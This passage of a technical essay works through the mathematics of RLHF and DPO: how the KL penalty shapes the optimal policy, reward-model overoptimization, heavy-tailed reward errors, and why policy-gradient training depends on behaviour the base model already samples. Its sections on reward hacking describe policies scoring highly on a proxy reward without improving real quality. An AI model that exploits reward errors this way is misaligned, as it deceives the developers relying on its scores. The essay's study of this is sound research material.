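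A finite reward can't reduce a positive probability to zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution for a model that should never curse. It gives every text with a curse zero probability and rescales the rest. In the RLHF formula, this would need a reward of minus infinity for those texts, but a reward model returns finite numbers. So at the optimum, any behaviour the SFT model could produce keeps some probability, and $\beta$ helps determine whether that probability is negligible.

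### Pricing a change

Suppose answers to a prompt show one of two behaviours, and the reward model scores one of them higher by $\Delta$. The reference policy produces the higher-scoring behaviour with probability $p$. This is the total over all the answers that show it, so it can be large even though each exact wording is very improbable. If $q$ is the behaviour's probability at the optimum, the formula becomes a statement about odds:

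$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

With $\Delta = 1$, the odds of a behaviour rise by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A behaviour that starts with probability 0.1 reaches 0.23 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.9996 at $\beta = 0.1$. One that starts with probability one in a million reaches only 0.022 even at $\beta = 0.1$.

Setting $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes the left side 1, and solving for the gap gives the lead in reward that the behaviour needs for an even split:

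$$\Delta_{1/2} = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose the starting model shows a behaviour with probability $p$. The change that makes the behaviour certain with the smallest KL divergence is to drop all the answers without it and keep the remaining ones in their old proportions. Each remaining answer then becomes $1/p$ times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$.

| Probability under the reference policy | Optimum at β = 1, reward gap 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1, reward gap 1 | Gap for an even split at β = 0.1 | KL cost of certainty, in nats |
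|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.99993 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.9996 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.957 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 | 0.022 | 1.38 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None is enough | Infinite |

The penalty for making a behaviour certain grows with the logarithm of its rarity in the starting model. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats to this penalty, or 0.69 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty therefore discourages change but rules out only behaviours that have zero probability in the starting model. Making the one-in-a-million behaviour certain would incur a penalty of 1.38 points for a gain of one point, so the optimal model produces it only 2% of the time.

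The same arithmetic shows why the penalty protects variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, or answers tied for first place. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If each token of a 300-token answer has a probability of 0.5 under the starting model, making the model produce exactly that answer every time would move it 208 nats from the starting model, a penalty of about 21 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. Making all answers to the café prompt frank, when 40% already are, adds a penalty of less than a tenth of a point.

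The optimum does not remove flattery completely. As the flattery rate approaches zero, the total penalty stays finite, but the added penalty for each further reduction grows without limit relative to the reward gained. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, the optimum reduces flattery from 60% of answers to about one in 15,000.

That figure also depends on the prompt, because each prompt has its own reference probabilities. Suppose the SFT model flatters 99.9% of the time when a user pleads for encouragement, and the reward gap is still 1. The optimum for this prompt leaves flattery at 4.3%, over 600 times the rate for the ordinary café prompt. Training divides the odds by the same 22,000 in both cases, so the trained policy still responds to the same triggers as the SFT model. This would count as reshaping by the definitions used here, even though flattery has almost disappeared from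 ordinary answers.

### The reference inside DPO

DPO comes from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

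$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the ratio $\rho_y$ for the better and the worse answer. DPO measures each answer's implied reward relative to the reference, and $\beta$ converts changes in log-probability into reward. The loss has no separate penalty term. If judges prefer a frank answer to a flattering one 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is one point. With enough such judgements, the loss is lowest when the odds of the frank answer against the flattering one have risen by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, the same factor as in RLHF.

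However, preference datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly, without ever reaching a minimum, and $\beta$ mainly controls how soon the pair's weight in the update shrinks. Suppose training has already raised the odds of the preferred answer over the other by a factor of $e^{10}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair still has 54% of its initial weight, whereas at $\beta = 1$ it has about 0.01%. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

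DPO constrains only the difference between the log-ratios of the better and worse answers, where each log-ratio compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting model. The better answer can therefore become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data. RLHF, unlike DPO, would sample and score some of those answers.

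Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a reference model even when no SFT model is available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so the prior still comes from imitation.

### From the formula to a training run

The formula describes the policy that maximises the objective, but training may not reach it. Fan notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective and need not reach its optimum. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the posterior.

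The update also relies on estimates from answers the policy has sampled. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an implementation typically applies the reward at the end of an answer and spreads the penalty over its tokens. Each sampled token contributes $\beta$ times the log of its new probability over its reference probability, so a token that has gone from 0.1 to 0.4 adds $1.39\beta$ to the penalty. A one-in-a-million behaviour may never appear in the sampled answers, in which case it cannot reach the 2% in the table.

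*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides some evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model further from its starting policy than its gain in reward requires. The paper compares PPO without a KL penalty to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence from the starting policy of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. PPO needed far more divergence to reach the same score. Since no policy can score higher than the closed-form optimum at the same divergence, much of PPO's movement away from the starting policy must have gained no reward.

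### Reward gained per nat

The calculations so far take the reward at face value. Gao and colleagues measured how much a reward model's errors matter by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against those proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

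$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Changing the size of the proxy hardly affected $a$, but larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and so allowed more optimisation before the decline.

The closed-form optimum can explain the early rise. If rewards across the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference policy. The gain is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, so doubling it takes four times the divergence.

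Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, as the formula predicts, but did not measurably raise the gold score. In their setup, it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and their largest policy had 6 billion parameters.

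Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of a gold reward. When fitted to these results, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far it is worth moving given the amount of preference data. They prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the true gain grows roughly as

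$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Beyond about $\log M$ nats, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only 2.3 nats.

The experiments testing the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The fits explained 97% to 99% of the variance. The experiments optimised by picking or reweighting sampled answers rather than running PPO, so the law is better evidence about what preference data can support than about what a full RLHF run achieves.

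### When the reward has extreme errors

A policy with a small KL divergence from the starting model can score highly without giving better answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether a high score reflects better answers depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. This probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

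Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward model overestimates an answer by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. An error of more than a million then has probability $10^{-12}$. A policy that gives such answers once in 10,000 raises the average reward by at least 100, yet its divergence from the reference is only about 0.002 nats. The quality of the other 9,999 answers is unchanged. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change in policy would produce a divergence of about 100 nats.

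Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward under the starting policy is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy is hardly more useful. A heavy-tailed reward also makes $Z(x)$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the closed-form optimum doesn't exist.

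The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit, provided that error and value are independent, both are light-tailed, and value has no upper limit. But they think independence probably fails in practice, so this result may not apply there.

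Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model overrates. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two models' rewards have light tails. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, rules out this form of failure. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

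### Very small penalties

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective does not refer to the starting model when $\beta = 0$. Some recipes keep a small penalty instead. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, once with no penalty and once with $\beta = 0.005$ for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that.

In one comparison on one task, the schedule improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. Taken at face value, the formula implies that such a weak penalty hardly restricts where training can end up. At $\beta = 0.005$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$, enough to make almost any behaviour dominant. The schedule probably helped by changing the path training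 took, since a model that keeps producing varied answers for longer has more to learn from.

Advice on whether to drop the penalty depends on the starting model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that arguments for removing it often concern base models that have had no SFT, and finds that the penalty helps with stability and variety in a model that has already had some SFT. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ during training works better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically updating the reference model works better than either.

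### Staying close without a penalty

A policy can stay close to its starting model even without the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with on-policy reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail reward and a KL coefficient of zero. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared each method's best results on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting, most sharply in mathematics.

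Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much it forgot. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variance in forgetting in language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network, where they could run hundreds of training runs to convergence. They averaged the divergence over the starting model's outputs. The RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's outputs instead, and divergence measured that way explained 93% in the small network. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor.

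An experiment on the science task compared four methods to find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less. Two methods learned from the model's own samples, and two from a fixed set of outside answers. In each pair, one method also made wrong answers less likely and the other didn't. Both methods that learned from the model's own samples reached a given accuracy with much less divergence from the starting model, while training against wrong answers made little difference.

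But SFT can also stay close to the starting policy. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on how far the target was from the starting policy, and on-policy sampling tends to lead to a nearby target.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. Under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training without a penalty converges to whichever perfect policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If the model can represent every distribution, this is the starting policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The closed-form RLHF optimum approaches the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that the family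 of policies has a geometry that neural networks don't generally have, and Shenfeld and colleagues offer it as an explanation of a tendency.

The experiments measured whether models kept their skills, but didn't test habits such as flattery. Still, there is no obvious reason why keeping a model close to its starting point would preserve its skills but not its habits, unless the reward distinguishes between them.

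The type of reward also affects how far training moves the policy. A pass-or-fail reward stops changing the policy once every sampled answer passes, whereas a reward model can nearly always score one acceptable answer above another. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, which used a reward model, divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so on-policy sampling alone did not keep those policies close to where they started.

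## Why reinforcement learning needs behaviour the model already produces

A training run may never reach the closed-form optimum, because the model learns only from answers it writes during the run. If the SFT model never writes a frank answer, it makes no difference how highly the reward model would have scored one.

### The slope of the reward

Most reinforcement learning for language models follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. For one prompt, the average reward and its gradient are

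$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second formula uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Its last form is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling those answers. Each update makes a sampled answer more probable in proportion to its score.

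*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this plain version, called REINFORCE, as the basis of PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so below-average answers become less probable. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, that group has no effect on the weights.

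Suppose again that answers show one of two behaviours. The better one has probability $p$ and a reward advantage of $\Delta$ over the other. Let $z$ be its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The average reward is a constant plus $p\Delta$, and $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The slope is $0.24\Delta$ when 40% of answers are frank, but only about $0.000001\Delta$ when one in a million is frank, however much better the frank answer is.

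Plain gradient ascent on $z$ changes the log-odds at a rate equal to this slope, so $p$ itself grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$. Integrating from a starting probability $p$ up to one half gives the time needed:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right] \approx \frac{1}{p\,\Delta} \quad \text{for small } p$$

One unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or ten steps at 0.1.

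| Starting probability | KL cost of certainty, in nats | Time to reach one half, for Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats to the KL penalty but multiplies the training time by about a thousand. The KL penalty is therefore a mild obstacle to learning rare behaviour compared with the gradient. This calculation assumes that each prompt has its own log-odds, but in a real network the prompts share weights, so training on one prompt can raise the log-odds on another.

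The slope is also small when $p$ is close to 1, so a bad habit is slow to disappear. Once the model rarely flatters, training has few examples of flattery to discourage, and the rate of flattery falls roughly as $1/(\Delta t)$. With $\Delta = 1$, going from 1% to 0.1% takes 900 units of time, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes another 9,000. A run that stops early can therefore leave much more flattery than the closed-form optimum would.

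### What sampling adds

These times assume an exact gradient, but a real run has to estimate it from samples. A million samples will contain about 100 instances of a behaviour with probability $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-8}$ the expected number is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance of finding none. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the model can pass only by showing the behaviour, a set of samples without it provides no training signal.

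The closed form does not reflect this. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reward lead of one point, the behaviour with an initial probability of $10^{-8}$ appears in 83% of the optimal policy's answers, but a run of a million samples would almost certainly never produce it.

### Coverage and its theorems

Coverage is how much probability a policy gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues measure it by the average number of samples needed to find an optimal answer:

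$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of optimal answers to prompt $x$. A smaller number means better coverage. If a model finds an optimal answer once in 5 samples on one prompt and once in 1,000 on another, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is about 500, nearly all of it from the hard prompt.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage. They compare the model $\hat\pi$ with the distribution of its training data, $\pi_D$:

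$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the data that the model produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so a smaller value is again better. They prove that an analogous quantity, which replaces $\pi_D$ with a policy that does the task well, determines whether best-of-$N$ sampling succeeds.

A low pretraining loss guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee is weak:

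$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

If a model loses 0.01 nats per token relative to the data, its divergence over 1,000-token answers is 10 nats, and bringing the bound down to 10% would take about $10^{44}$ samples. Chen and colleagues found that next-token training does much better than this bound suggests, a result they call the coverage principle. Coverage improves with more data without the same dependence on length, and it improves faster for larger $N$. In a small graph-reasoning task, the trained models' KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length while their coverage stayed about the same.

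The theorem assumes that the model class contains the data distribution and that training finds the model with the lowest loss on the data. Applying it to a task also requires the data to contain good answers with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues prove a link only to best-of-$N$ sampling. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

A model with good overall coverage can also miss rare behaviours. If one training answer in 10,000 shows a certain behaviour and the model gives that answer zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage measure rises by only 0.0001. A model can therefore be an excellent starting point for most tasks and still produce no examples of a particular behaviour for reinforcement learning to reward.

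Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove limits for reinforcement learning itself. In their model, each prompt has one correct answer of $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices for each token. Training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, and some setting of that layer prefers the correct next token to every other by a margin $\gamma$. If the policy that does the sampling gives the correct answer a probability of at least $\alpha$, a policy-gradient method can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks of order

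$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the same dependence on rarity as in the two-behaviour calculation.

The base-model barrier concerns prompts where $\alpha$ is no better than chance, which is $k^{-N}$ for a response of $N$ tokens with $k$ choices per token. Any method that sees only pass-or-fail rewards may need on the order of $k^N$ checks in the worst case to reduce the error on those prompts. With two choices per token and 100 tokens, that is about $10^{30}$ checks. If a grader instead checks each token as the model writes it, the number of checks grows with $Nk$, which is 200 in this example.

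The paper illustrates the barrier with a synthetic task of 128 tokens and 32 choices per token. On four of the 32 typical prompts, the model started with a probability below $10^{-12}$ of answering correctly. Pass-or-fail rewards left this probability near zero on all four, while token-by-token rewards raised the average across them. The paper also compares Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the success rate on problems the base model sometimes solved, but neither model solved any of the hardest ones in 64 attempts per problem. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the synthetic task.

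### Giving and denying a model its starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how reinforcement learning depends on a behaviour's starting probability by changing that probability directly. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were a particular film quotation, and trained another copy to avoid the quotation. They then ran reinforcement learning on both copies and on the unmodified model, with a reward for producing the exact quotation.

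| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Taught the quotation, before | Taught the quotation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. Among the unmodified models, the largest did worst, because the quotation never appeared in its 10,000 test samples. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly.

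Clay and colleagues then replaced the exact-match reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%, up from 10% with exact matching. But the copy that had been taught the quotation did worse than it had with exact matching, probably because near misses already earned high rewards.

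In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to solve one competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. At the start, it solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10%, and training with a reward that gave partial credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92%. Some of the model's successful derivations differed from the one used to fine-tune the taught copy.

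Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense reward, which grades partial progress, can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, but their results support a weaker claim. The two successes started from rates of 0.5% and 3.9%, which are low but easy to sample. The copy trained to avoid the right answer learned to collect partial credit under the dense reward, averaging a reward of about 0.6, but none of its 128 test answers was correct. The mathematics result also comes from a single problem and used a reward built around its known solution.

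### How many successes a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much success reinforcement learning needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time unless the lock has changed. In the 5% of cases where it has, only another tool, such as a hammer, works. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. After the key fails twice, there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, so the hammer is the better choice.

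The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer in time, then trained the models with GRPO and no KL penalty. When the switch appeared in one in 23 of the decisions that followed two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning cut the small probability the model had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

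One number, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

$$S = \sum_{g} \big[1 - (1 - q_g)^{n}\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $q_g$ is the starting model's chance of both switching and winning in one attempt at group $g$'s problem. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning the switch. With 10 groups the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten.

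The total number of attempts was a much weaker predictor of whether a run learned the switch. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 covers 400 problems, of which only about 20 have a changed lock, so the count can't get much above 20. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned the switch. Groups of 4 spread the same number of attempts over 25,600 problems, and 9 of 10 runs learned it. When the 400 problems were shown eight times each, all 10 runs learned it.

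When the model produced the behaviour at only one decision in 232, every run failed to learn it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then ran 20 more with budgets four and eight times as large. Based on the count, they expected 15.1 of the new runs to learn the behaviour, and 15 did. A behaviour that looks impossible to learn through reinforcement learning may therefore only be too rare for the budget.

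Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine tested kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other kinds of obstacle were enough because training had reinforced a general skill, trying the other tool after the usual one fails. This kind of transfer is the main reason a shared network can depart from the prompt-by-prompt calculation. It also means the behaviour a model has to sample can be broader than the exact answer its developers want.

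The count remained the best predictor across 12 changes to the recipe and 910 further runs, with models of up to 85 million parameters. The threshold did change, and a strong KL penalty, for example, raised it by about half. The figure of 35 is specific to this game, and nobody has tested the count in a large pretrained model.

### When training destroys its own coverage

An answer that starts with a good probability can lose it during training. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers, and training can set each answer's score freely. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The exact policy gradient for answer $y$'s score is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $J$ is the current average reward.

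| Answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient for its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.10 | 1.0 | +0.014 |
| Decent | 0.85 | 0.9 | +0.030 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.0 | −0.043 |

The average reward is 0.865. Training pushes the decent answer up about twice as strongly as the excellent one, because the model produces the decent answer much more often. The excellent answer's probability falls, even as the average reward rises. Once the bad answer has almost gone, the excellent answer's probability starts to rise again, but from a lower level and with only a small lead in reward.

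Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be extreme. In a problem they construct, the starting model produces the best answer at least about one time in six. REINFORCE with exact gradients first drives that probability down to an exponentially small value, then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Best-of-$N$ sampling from the original model would find the answer in a handful of tries.

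A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The two-behaviour case helps explain why. With the penalty, the slope becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds under the reference policy. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies the penalty as well as the reward, so the penalty's pull on a behaviour also weakens as the behaviour becomes rare. Developers could raise $\beta$, but then the optimum stays too close to the starting model.

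The proposed repair is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest version of the model. If each round reaches its own optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\, r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J^\star - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \ln \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}}{t}$$

where $J^\star$ is the highest possible average reward, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ are the starting policy and its coverage. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ have the same optimum as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$. The difference is in the path, since each round multiplies the odds of a better answer by a fixed factor instead of changing them in proportion to how often the answer appears. The number of rounds depends on the logarithm of $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$, although the samples needed to carry out each round still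 grow in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ itself.

Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its optimum, the model keeps at least half its original probability of giving an optimal answer on most prompts. Their full guarantees for particular algorithms mostly assume fixed features and a reward that is linear in those features. Their demonstration uses a toy problem with exact gradients, so it is still unknown how often coverage collapses in real language models. Resetting the reference also has a drawback for anyone who uses the penalty to preserve the SFT model's behaviour, because after several resets the penalty no longer keeps the policy near that model.

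### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025). The paper compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^k$. According to the summary in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the models trained by reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but the base models often caught up when $k$ was large.

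Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set with probability 0.02. Reinforcement learning then raises that probability to 0.9 on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, a change researchers call sharpening. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model solves more problems for someone who can ask 256 times and check the answers.

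Experiments with random rewards give some support to the sharpening view. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores rose. Since the rewards contained no information, the improvement must have come from what the model could already do. The same training lowered an OLMo 3 model's score on grade-school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

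One reply to Yue and colleagues is that some of the base models' correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the answer to a problem is a whole number between 0 and 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the base models' successful solutions to check that the reasoning was valid. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model kept its lead at large $k$. This result depends on how reliably the grader recognises sound reasoning, which is harder than checking a numerical answer.

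Another reply is that most runs stop too early. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. It reported gains even on tasks where the base model had failed every attempt. These gains don't show that the model learned something it could never have sampled, because a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of 1%, and a long run draws far more than 256 samples. The hammer experiment had the same pattern, with no learning on the normal budget and reliable learning on a larger one.

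The strongest case that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing behaviour comes from combining skills. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions $f$ and $g$ but no combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute $f(g(x))$. Qu tested when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41732 becomes 17324. The other adds three to the first digit, so 41732 becomes 71732. Each test problem needs two to four operations, including both kinds, and the model is rewarded only if every step is right.

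Qu trained three small models until they could perform each operation alone almost perfectly. None solved any of 150 held-out combinations of these operations in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of them still solved none. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%, because before reinforcement learning it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

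A small amount of SFT on combinations changed the outcome of reinforcement learning for the other two models. After SFT on 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the held-out problems on the first attempt and 18% within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised those figures to 45% and 48%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, after SFT on 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt figure from 19% to 87% and the figure within 64 attempts from 53% to 97%.

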